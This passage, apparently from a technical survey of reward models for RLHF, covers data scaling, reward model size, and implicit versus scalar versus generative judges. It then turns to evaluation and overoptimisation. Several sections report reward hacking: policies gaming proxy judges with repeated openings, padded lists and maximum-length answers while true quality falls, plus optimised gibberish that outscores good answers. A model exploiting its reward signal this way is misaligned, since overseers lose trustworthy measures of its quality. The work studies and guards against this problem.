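3. Train reward models on random subsets of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 comparisons, dividing them by prompt. Test all three on the same new prompts, with answers from the current policy as well as some near misses and off-topic answers. The test needs to be large. If two reward models differ in correctness on 10% of the pairs, a test of 2,000 pairs measures the difference between them with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

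4. Use the last doubling to predict the next. If gains follow √(log M), going from 40,000 to 80,000 comparisons should bring 97% of the improvement seen between 20,000 and 40,000. If instead a shortfall is shrinking as 1/√M, it should bring 71%. After a doubling that added one point, the company might therefore expect another 0.7 to 1.0.

5. Try other kinds of data on a small scale. Add 5,000 comparisons of the usual kind to the 10,000 subset, then replace these with 5,000 on new prompts, and then with 5,000 carefully checked near misses. The best use of the money may be a different kind of comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) advises that when human labels are scarce, developers should generate more candidate answers for each comparison and have the rater pick the best. When language models can label cheaply, it favours fewer candidates and more comparisons.

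6. Work out the price of a point. Another 40,000 labels at 50 cents cost $20,000, so an improvement of 0.7 to 1.0 points would cost between $20,000 and $29,000 a point. The doubling after that would cost twice as much and probably bring less. The researchers behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggest stopping once a further million curated comparisons adds less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points. A smaller project can set its own limit in dollars per point before it sees the results.

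## How large the reward model must be, and what form it should take

A reward model can learn from comparisons only the distinctions that its network can make. Developers therefore have to choose the network's number of parameters, the language model it starts from and the way it turns a text into a score as carefully as they choose the data.

### Why a small reward model might be enough, and why it might not

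Checking an answer is often easier than writing one. For example, finding a round trip by road that visits every town on a map exactly once can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed trip by tracing it on the map. If most judging is like this, a reward model can be much smaller than the policy. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT work used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

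Checking a fact is no easier than recalling it. To detect that an explanation of Schrödinger's cat says "entanglement" instead of "superposition", a reward model needs the same knowledge of physics as a policy that gets the word right. Without that knowledge, the reward model will still return a score, but the score can only reflect things like length, tone and layout. Since the policy can write about anything it has learned, the reward model would need at least the policy's knowledge.

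Both arguments are right about some answers. A reward model needs little knowledge to reject a bread recipe offered as an explanation of the sky, but it can reliably reject a wrong date only if it has learned the right one. We therefore expect extra parameters to help most with factual errors.

### What improves with size

In the broadest public test of this, *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons. They took pairs of answers to the same question on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one, so they didn't have to pay for labels. In a trial with 800,000 comparisons per website, StackExchange gave better results overall than Reddit or Quora. StackExchange's mathematics board alone did about as well, even on tests of general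 chat.

As training went on, they measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources, and found three patterns.

Three of the sets pair a good answer with one that reads well but contains a planted error, strays from the question or leaves something out. On these sets, the loss at all three sizes fell as a power law in the number of comparisons. So even the smallest network kept getting better at spotting deceptive answers, although nobody had written such answers for the training data.

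Six sets test objective knowledge, such as mathematics, code and science. The model with 1.5 billion parameters improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on short programs and on following exact instructions, but got worse on harder sets, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

The last three sets contain subjective preferences from users of a chatbot website, trained annotators and GPT-4. On these sets, more training data didn't help models of any size, and the two larger models performed about equally.

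Wang and colleagues attribute part of this last result to style. Early in training, their models were right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer and 57% of the time when voters had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed level on the first group and slowly rose on the second, and larger models came to depend less on length. A model that ignores length scores lower on a test whose labels favour longer answers. When the researchers adjusted the test scores for length and formatting, the largest model overtook the middle one on the human labels, but extra data still did not improve the scores.

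They also fine-tuned ordinary 7- and 72-billion-parameter language models on another set of 800,000 comparisons, without the StackExchange stage. Both sizes were trained on the same data, so they can be compared directly. The table shows accuracy after the adjustment for style.

| Test | 7 billion | 72 billion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 76.6% | 87.8% | +11.2 |
| General knowledge | 68.0% | 79.0% | +11.0 |
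| Code | 65.4% | 72.2% | +6.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 57.3% | 62.5% | +5.2 |
| Well-written answers with a hidden flaw | 83.4% | 87.9% | +4.5 |
| Planted factual errors in chat | 82.2% | 85.7% | +3.5 |
| Preferences of chatbot users | 66.2% | 68.1% | +1.9 |
| Harmlessness | 62.9% | 60.5% | −2.4 |

The gains from size are largest on questions with a right answer that the reward model must recall or derive. On graduate-level science, even the larger model scored only 12.5 points above guessing. A policy trained against it on such questions would get the wrong signal more than a third of the time.

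The StackExchange stage could partly make up for scarce data. With 7,000 comparisons for fine-tuning, it raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on code from 60.8% to 69.3%. With 800,000 comparisons, it raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.5%.

### Reward models larger than the policy

If a reward model needs only the policy's knowledge, making it larger than the policy should help little. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) tested this with short stories, which no program can check for correctness. Gao and colleagues had already found less overoptimisation with larger reward models, but they used scalar models of up to 3 billion parameters. The new experiment used generative reward models, or judges, that read two stories and name the better one.

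1. **A gold judge.** The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit. Readers' votes supplied the labels. On pairs held back from training, the gold judge agreed with the votes 79% of the time.
2. **Ten proxy judges.** The gold judge labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and smaller Qwen3 models learned from its labels. They had 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. At each size, an answer-only judge gave its verdict at once and a thinking judge wrote out its reasoning first.
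3. **Policies.** Policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters learned through online DPO. At each step the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, and the proxy judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts contradicted each other, the training program dropped the pair.
4. **Ratings.** Every ten steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts. The gold judge compared stories from different stages and runs, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings.

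A 4-billion-parameter policy did better with larger answer-only judges, even when they were much larger than the policy. Averaged over the five best stages of each run, the policy's rating was 1467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The 163-point gap between the first and last means that the gold judge would prefer the story from the policy with the 14-billion-parameter judge about 72% of the time.

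Raychev and colleagues fitted the 16 main runs with a formula in which the rating depends on the logarithms of the judge and policy sizes. Doubling the size of an answer-only judge was associated with 136 more Elo points, enough to win about 69% of comparisons, and doubling the size of the policy with 176 more. With thinking judges, the figures were 116 and 119 respectively. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation, but it has six fitted numbers for only 16 runs, one per combination. Between 4 and 14 billion parameters, the actual gain was closer to 90 points per doubling, so the 136-point figure describes this experiment only roughly and is a poor basis for predicting the results of another.

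The split of parameters between the policy and the judge also mattered. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge scored 1645, while a 4-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter judge scored 1513. With thinking judges, the pairing with the larger policy scored lower, at 1402 compared with 1488.

The gold judge, another Qwen3 model, produced all these ratings and also the labels for the proxies. A larger proxy may therefore match the gold judge's quirks more closely, as well as its preferences. In the run where the policy and the answer-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage began with the same line. A judge that sees two stories at a time cannot penalise this repetition, though anyone who read ten of the stories would notice it. The experiment is good evidence that larger judges help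 a policy get higher ratings from the gold judge, but weaker evidence that they lead to better stories.

Results from other tasks are mostly similar. *Nemotron-Cascade* compares reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters under one training recipe. The policy trained with the largest reward model had the best style-adjusted score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, and was about 3% more accurate on competition mathematics than the policy trained with the smallest. The differences on code were under 1%. Training with the 7-billion-parameter model mainly made the policy's answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model.

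*RANGER* (2026), which trains an agent to search through linked data, found that a larger judge helped only up to a point. With a judge of 8 billion parameters, the agent did worse than an existing method. Using a judge of 24 billion parameters improved the results greatly, but going up to 128 billion added very little. The smallest judge also gave the most generous scores, which may have left more errors for the agent to exploit.

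A large reward model can also help by transferring knowledge to the policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used a judge with 27 billion parameters to train a policy with 1.7 billion, and acknowledges that much of the benefit could come from a strong model teaching a weak one. Why the method works may not matter to a company with a small policy, but it matters a great deal to a laboratory training its most capable model, which has no stronger model to use as the judge.

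### When a smaller reward model does better

A larger reward model is not reliably better than a smaller one when the two also differ in other ways. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, point out two families of scalar reward models in which a smaller model averaged higher across three benchmarks than a larger one.

| Scalar reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
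| InternLM2, 20 billion | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.9 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| Skywork, 27 billion | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.2 |

The pattern is less surprising when each benchmark's scores are read separately. Both larger models did better on RewardBench, and the larger InternLM2 model also did better on RM-Bench. Most of the shortfall comes from RMB, whose labels are mainly GPT-4's preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness test on which the 72-billion-parameter model in *WorldPM* did worse is also part of RMB. The two Skywork models start from different language models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. These cases show that a developer can't choose a reward model by its parameter count, but they are weak evidence that extra parameters do harm.

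A small model can also provide a more useful training signal. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that trained the same policy on science questions and varied only the judge. The policy trained with a compact judge of 1.7 billion parameters scored higher than one trained with a larger generative judge. Its score was 0.388, a gain of 0.053, with a stated uncertainty of 0.037. Larger versions of the compact judge tended to give nearly every answer a score close to the limit. Under GRPO, the policy learns very little when the judge rates a whole group of answers excellent, even if the judge is right.

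### Why implicit reward models have trouble with new wording

Developers also have to decide how the network produces its score. A scalar model and an implicit one can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss. The scalar model multiplies its representation of the whole answer by a list of weights. The implicit model's score is

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

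where π is the language model after training on the comparisons and π_ref is the same model before.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show why this small difference matters. They hold the network's representations fixed and calculate how one training step on a comparison changes the score of some other answer. For a scalar model,

change in score = η (1 − p) × h(other) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)].

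Here η is the step size, p is the probability the model gave the correct label, and h is the representation of an answer. The other answer's score rises if its representation lies more in the direction of the preferred answer's than of the rejected one's. Its exact wording affects the change only through h, which tends to be similar for paraphrases.

An implicit model has a separate set of output weights for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose every answer is a single word, and people preferred "Yes" to "No". The loss depends on the difference between the log probabilities of these two words. Both probabilities contain the same normalising sum over the vocabulary, which cancels in the difference, so training changes only the weights for "Yes" and "No". The scores of two words that never appeared in training, such as "Agreed" and "Never", start equal and stay equal however long training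 continues, so the implicit model can't rank them. A scalar model can rank them correctly if its network represents "Agreed" much like "Yes".

On longer answers, the implicit reward model can do worse than random guessing. Tokens that could fill the same position share a fixed total probability, so making "I agree" more probable can make "Sure" less probable. Raising the score of a good answer may therefore lower the score of its paraphrase.

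Razin and colleagues tested this on statements that a language model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four answers that agreed, which were labeled as preferred in the training data, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these perfectly. When the same opinions were reworded, the scalar models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time.

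Real data gave a less extreme result. The next table averages over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | More of the same data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | More of the same data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
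| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models were far worse when familiar content appeared in an unfamiliar form, but about ten points better at judging mathematics and code after training on chat. The researchers do not explain this advantage. For a reward model used in training, the weakness probably matters more than the advantage, since most of what a policy writes is familiar content in new words.

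Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared scalar and implicit reward models under changes of dataset, prompt and answer source. On data like their training data, neither form had an advantage. On unfamiliar data, the scalar model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at most. Over repeated rounds of DPO, a 2-billion-parameter policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% when a scalar model labelled the new pairs, and to 11.1% when the implicit model did. The new prompts were mostly chat and summaries, which may be why the study found no sign of the advantage on mathematics and code.

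Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones without learning to write correct answers. Some researchers had blamed the gap on the possibility that it might have to learn to write them first, because its score comes from the probability of writing an answer. To score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one, an implicit model need not raise the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the language model originally wrote a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, it could learn to score every correct answer above every incorrect one and still write a correct answer only about once in 45 million attempts.

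They confirmed this with round trips on a map like the one described earlier. An implicit model with a billion parameters distinguished valid trips from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the scalar version's 98.0%, but it never produced a valid trip. So judging can be easier than writing, even within a single network. The problem with implicit models is how they carry a judgement over to other words.

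### Protecting what pre-training provides

The scalar model's advantage depends on its representations, and training on comparisons can damage them. The new output layer starts with random weights, so the first updates to the rest of the network are partly random. Freezing the rest of the network and training only the output layer avoids this, but then the reward model can't adapt enough to the task.

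Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, take a middle course. They keep the language model's original output layer beside the new one and train both together:

total loss = (1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text loss.

The text loss falls as the original layer gives the preferred answer a higher probability. Both layers use the same representations, so the network must stay good at producing text while it learns to score it.

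The idea comes from an adversarial problem in which the reward model must fit the comparisons while keeping down the highest reward that any KL-penalised policy could obtain from it. The formula for the best such policy is known, so the researchers could substitute it into the problem, which left the ordinary loss plus two losses on generated text. The method they tested follows this derivation only loosely, because it gives the scores and the text separate output layers.

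The table shows their results with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The last two columns come from tests unlike the training data.

| Reward model | Comparisons | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary training | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Average or minimum of three models | 400,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
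| With the text loss | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary training | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| With the text loss | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

Trained on a tenth of the comparisons, the model with the text loss did better on both unfamiliar tests than an ordinary model trained on the full set, and slightly worse on familiar data. It also matched or beat the combination of three models on two of the three tests, though it required training and running only one network.

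Yang and colleagues report less overoptimisation with both best-of-n and PPO, again using a small policy and a learned gold model. Their networks of 2 and 7 billion parameters are small by today's standards, and a network that starts with better representations may gain less from the extra loss. But the loss needs no new data, so a developer with few comparisons can easily try it.

### What written reasoning adds

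A scalar model must compute its score in one pass through the network, which allows only a fixed number of steps. A judge that writes before scoring can use its own text as working space. Computer scientists have shown that this lets a network of fixed depth solve problems that it almost certainly couldn't solve in one pass, whatever its width.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in value models, which read part of a solution and predict whether the policy will finish it correctly. Between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, models that output a number directly all had about the same error. Models that reasoned in writing improved more reliably with size. The limit doesn't apply to all reward models, since the scalar models in *WorldPM* did improve with size. Predicting what a policy will do next is also a different task from judging a finished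 answer.

The judges in *RM-R1* first classify the prompt by type. For a chat prompt, the judge writes weighted criteria and compares the answers on each. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself and then checks the two answers against its solution. This makes a small judge much less appealing, because solving the problem requires much the same ability as the policy has.

Chen and colleagues began with about 8,700 examples of reasoning written by stronger language models, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct verdict. With 32 billion parameters, the resulting judge averaged 81.2 over three benchmarks, compared with 77.4 for the same network trained on the same data to give only the verdict. The advantage was also present when both versions learned from just the smaller set of examples, at 79.2 against 76.6. Accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning allowed,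 from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and with the size of the network:

| Parameters | Average over three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9 |
| 14 billion | 77.8 |
| 32 billion | 81.2 |

So written reasoning makes a given judge more accurate on a fixed test, but it doesn't make up for weaker data. The best *RM-R1* judge scored 83.9 on RM-Bench, well below Skywork's later scalar model, which has a quarter as many parameters.

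A reward model's purpose is to train policies, and higher accuracy on a fixed test does not guarantee better ones. In the story experiment, Raychev and colleagues found that thinking judges agreed with the gold labels more often than answer-only judges at every size. Unexpectedly, when the judges trained policies, the answer-only judge led to the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched pairs of runs. The exception was the smallest policy. The answer-only judge's average lead was 126 points, and five of the eight leads were clearly above zero when the researchers resampled the gold judge's comparisons to estimate the uncertainty.

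Policies trained with thinking judges also lost more of their gains, falling by an average of 130 points from their peak to the end of the run, against 60 with answer-only judges. Larger policies peaked sooner. With a thinking judge of 4 billion parameters, the smaller policies were still near their best at the end, after about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at around step 130. In one run, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, as its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The two ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions are comparable.)

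Training the judge for longer could also make the resulting policy worse. A thinking judge was right on 79.2% of the fixed test after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test can still train a worse policy, because the test contains stories by people, while in training the judge evaluates stories by a policy that keeps changing. It also matters which pairs the judge gets wrong. In DPO, how a reversed label changes the update depends on the pair, so two judges with the same error rate can push a policy towards quite different writing. If pairs with contradictory verdicts are dropped, each judge also in effect selects the policy's training data.

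None of this shows that reasoning itself was the cause. The answer-only judges were trained to imitate the gold labels and the thinking judges were trained with reinforcement learning, so they differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The gold judge was also an answer-only model and may share some tendencies with the answer-only proxies. A much larger Qwen3 model compared stories from the best policies in two of the matched pairs and chose the one from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference.

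*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests how training can spoil a judge's reasoning. The researchers trained judges that list criteria, give a verdict on each and then choose a winner, and checked them against people's written feedback.

| Training | Correct winner | Correct on single criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a larger model | 72.8% | 58.6% |
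| The same, then rewarding the correct winner | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| The same, then rewarding the winner and the steps | 76.7% | 65.8% |

Rewarding only the judge's choice of winner improved its picks but worsened the reasoning meant to lead to them. The judge had learned to adjust its separate verdicts to fit the winner it was going to choose. RIGHTDIFF, the judge trained to list material differences, showed the same problem.

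To reward the steps, the researchers trained a separate checking model that receives one criterion at a time, without the judge's final choice. The judge receives credit for each verdict that matches the checker's. A checker with 4 billion parameters worked as well as one with 8 billion and better than an untrained model with 32 billion, so training mattered more than size for this narrow task. Policies trained with DPO on the improved judge's choices also did slightly better on two chat benchmarks, averaging 48.8 compared with 47.1 for the best alternatives.

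A general-purpose judge must cover many subjects, and training on one can interfere with another. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) added subjects one after another to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
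| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Each addition reduced accuracy in mathematics somewhat, and a judge trained without safety data became worse at safety than it had been before training. Su and colleagues reduced this interference by training a specialist for each subject and then teaching a single judge to imitate the right specialist token by token. This raised the average over eight benchmarks by about 5% relative to training on the mixture.

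### What the choice costs

Suppose a policy writes eight 500-token answers to each prompt, and the reward model must score them all. The table counts the tokens the reward model processes, excluding the prompt. The judges compare every pair of answers in both orders, which makes 56 judgements per prompt.

| Form | Tokens per prompt |
|---|---|
| Scalar | 4,000 |
| Implicit (each answer goes through two language models) | 8,000 |
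| Answer-only judge | 56,000 |
| Thinking judge that writes 1,000 tokens each time | 112,000 |

Comparing each answer with a single reference answer would cut the last two figures to 16,000 and 32,000, but would give less information about how the eight answers rank. The thinking judge's total understates how slow it is, because it has to write its tokens one by one, while a network can read many at once.

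A scalar reward model can therefore be large and still practical to run. By the usual rule of thumb, running a network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. A policy with 8 billion parameters needs about 64 billion operations for each token that it writes and learns from. A scalar reward model of the same size adds about 16 billion, or 25%, and one with 32 billion parameters doubles the total. With the same amount of computation, a developer may do better with a large scalar model than with a small judge that reasons at length, unless scoring an answer requires working through the problem.

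Benchmark scores can narrow the list of reward models, but short training runs are a better basis for the final choice. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* selects its judge this way, by how much the policy improves. A developer with three candidates could train a small policy against each for a few hundred steps, save several checkpoints from each run, and have people compare the results without knowing which reward model produced them. If a language model must do the comparing instead, it should come from a different family than the candidates, so it is less likely to share their mistakes.

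## Checking the reward model and limiting what is asked of it

Even short training runs take time and need people to judge the results, so developers can test only a few reward models this way. They usually screen the candidates on fixed answers first. Once they have chosen a reward model, they still have to monitor the policy during training and limit how far it is optimized for a high score.

### What RewardBench 2 measures

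*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the original RewardBench harder by giving most prompts one right answer and three wrong ones. A reward model passes such a prompt if it scores the right answer highest, so guessing would pass 25% of the time. A model that scores the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time would pass 73% of the time if its mistakes on the three comparisons were independent. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users.

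The last column of the table gives the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average (84.1) in the published results.

| Part | Prompts | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contain factual errors, some of them deliberately subtle | 84.6 |
| Exact instructions | 160 | Break a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reach a wrong result | 77.6 |
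| Safety | 450 | Comply with a request they should refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Respond to a slightly different prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Are wrong where several right answers exist | 81.2 |

The Ties questions test the size of score gaps as well as their order. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, every right colour should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5, the order is correct, but a policy would gain four times as much reward by switching from green to red as from brown to green.

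The benchmark covers near misses in Factuality and off-topic answers in Focus, but no part of it contains gibberish. This gap is serious because the model with the highest average scored the optimised gibberish of Zhang and colleagues above good answers.

### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

Three groups have compared accuracy on fixed answers with what happens when the reward model is in use. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had nine reward models label training data for DPO. They put the resulting policies on a public website, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with different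 shares of the labels reversed, and treated each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. They measured success as

(gold reward after training on the proxy − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward after training on the gold model − gold reward at the start).

| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
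| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.64 |

Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-16 well, but best-of-16 shifts the distribution of answers by only 1.8 nats. Accuracy is less predictive for reinforcement learning, where its correlation with results is 0.64, so it accounts for about 41% of the variation. Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Their reward models differed only in random label errors. Real reward models also differ in systematic biases, such as a bias toward longer answers, which could make accuracy even less predictive.

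The figure of 0.77 is uncertain because it comes from only nine reward models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and because Frick and colleagues compared many measures before finding the best one. The policies also differed little in quality. Users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time, and four of the nine reward models left the policy rated slightly lower than before training. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, but the researchers had picked the nine models partly for doing well on that benchmark, so their scores varied little.

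Frick and colleagues obtained a slightly higher correlation, 0.80, when they judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average across categories. The improvement is too small to mean much with nine models, but the reasoning is sound, since a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category.

Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. The reward models that scored lowest on their benchmark produced worse policies, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced almost equally good ones. The comparison uses the best checkpoint from each run, so it leaves out how far quality fell afterwards.

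The origin of the reward model made a larger difference. The policy was Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Reward models built on Meta's own fine-tuned version of that base often failed to improve the policy, even when their benchmark scores were among the highest. Reward models trained on a different set of prompts also did worse. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's family, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

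*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites Wen and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues on the weak link between a reward model's benchmark score and the performance of policies trained with it. It suggests that part of the problem is calibration, since an accuracy test checks only which answer scores higher, not by how much.

### A mistake that grows while accuracy rises

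An average over all test answers can hide the one mistake that training will reinforce. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scores camera images. On the arm's attempts before training, a success scored higher than a failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. The average was high because most failures were attempts that got nowhere, which the reward model easily scored low.

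Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. Training with the simulator's record of the task as the reward raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6.

The formula for the best KL-penalised policy explains the pattern. If p is the share of some kind of answer, then at the start of optimisation

rate of change of log p, as 1/β grows = average score of that kind − average score of all answers.

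A mistake becomes more common if it scores above the policy's average, even when the right answer scores higher still. Suppose a policy explains the blue sky correctly in 20% of its answers, swaps red and blue in 10%, and rambles in 70%. If the reward model scores these answers 2.0, 1.8 and 0, the average is 0.58. At β = 1, the best policy is right 53% of the time and swaps the colours 22% of the time. Checking only the share of right answers would show an improvement but miss that the fluent error had more than doubled.

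Developers can check for this before training. They sample answers from the policy, sort the wrong ones by type, and compare each type's average score with the average score of all the answers it could replace. In nine robot studies on two tasks, the check correctly predicted whether training would amplify the mistake, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction beforehand. Nobody has yet shown that it works as well for text, where mistakes come in many more types. Under strong optimisation, each type's highest scores matter more than its average.

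### A test plan for all four kinds of answer

The rail company that wants to train a policy to answer refund questions could test its reward model in six steps. It should set the pass marks before anyone sees the results.

1. Start with ordinary answers. Take 300 recent questions, sample several answers to each from the current policy, and have staff rank them. Wen and colleagues found that more answers per question made accuracy a better predictor of the trained policy, even with the same number of labels. Report each type of question separately and give most weight to the worst result.

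2. Add near misses. Use the paired test described earlier, in which one fact differs. Then collect the policy's own mistakes and apply the check of Luo and colleagues to each type.

3. Test off-topic answers by borrowing them. Put a correct answer about refunds beside a correct answer about lost luggage, score both under the refund question, then score both under the luggage question. The order should reverse. Include a few answers that start well and drift, and a few cases where the right answer is a refusal.

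4. Test text that is not language in two ways. First compare each correct answer with a copy in which a tenth of the words are random, and with strings of random tokens. Then search for high scores by repeatedly changing tokens in a meaningless answer and keeping the changes that raise its score. Record the highest score that the search reaches, not the average.

5. Run best-of-n at rising n. Draw 1,024 answers to each of 200 questions, and find the highest-scoring answer among 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and all 1,024 of them. Staff then grade at most 1,200 answers without knowing which n each came from.

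6. Run a short training session with the policy that the company will actually use, since a reward model that suits one policy may not suit another.

For the fifth step, Frick and colleagues suggest recording both the best quality at any n and the quality at the largest n. If quality at the largest n is lower, the reward model has already begun to select bad answers. With 200 questions and a success rate near 80%, each point on the curve has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so a dip of two or three points may be chance. A curve that keeps rising gives only limited reassurance, because best-of-1,024 corresponds to 5.9 nats of KL divergence and reinforcement learning can go several times further.

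Raters need the refund rules in front of them when they grade answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that if human approval is used both to train the reward model and to judge the resulting policy, failures in training and evaluation will be correlated. If raters trust a confident but wrong deadline, the reward model learns to score it highly, the policy learns to write it, and the same raters then approve of the policy.

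### Watching for decline during training

A reward model can pass all these tests and still fail later, because the policy will write answers that nobody has tested. A study from August 2026 recorded such a failure as it happened. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained policies on medical questions with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. A small language model acted as the training judge and marked each criterion as met or not. The reward was

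R = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights.

Every 20 steps, the researchers also tested the policy on 1,000 difficult medical questions from another source, with rubrics written by physicians. The training judge and a stronger model from another company both graded the answers, and the stronger model's score served as the gold score.

Both scores rose at first. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. By step 600, the gap had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points. The reward on the training questions averaged about 98% over the last 200 steps, so the policy looked nearly perfect in the training log.

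On these questions the gold score fell modestly, to an average of 28.2% over the last 200 steps. It fell much more steeply, from 67.5% to about 46%, when the researchers trained the same model on science questions. They ran each condition only once, and the gold judge is a language model that can be wrong. But a judge that was always too strict by the same amount would lower the whole curve, and couldn't make it bend downwards while the other curve rose.

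Written criteria don't remove overoptimisation. Many of the criteria were generic, such as being well organised, and the policy learned to satisfy them with repeated headings and placeholder lists. Nearly all the training judge's errors favoured the policy. It rejected at most 3.1% of the criteria that the gold judge accepted, but late in training it accepted about 40% of those the gold judge rejected.

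The gold judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. If each training step involves 2,048 answers, using the gold judge to grade 1,000 answers every 20 steps would increase the cost of judging by about half, and grading 200 would increase it by about a tenth. Some warning signs are free to record. Every answer late in the science run hit the length limit, so a plot of average length would have shown that something was wrong.

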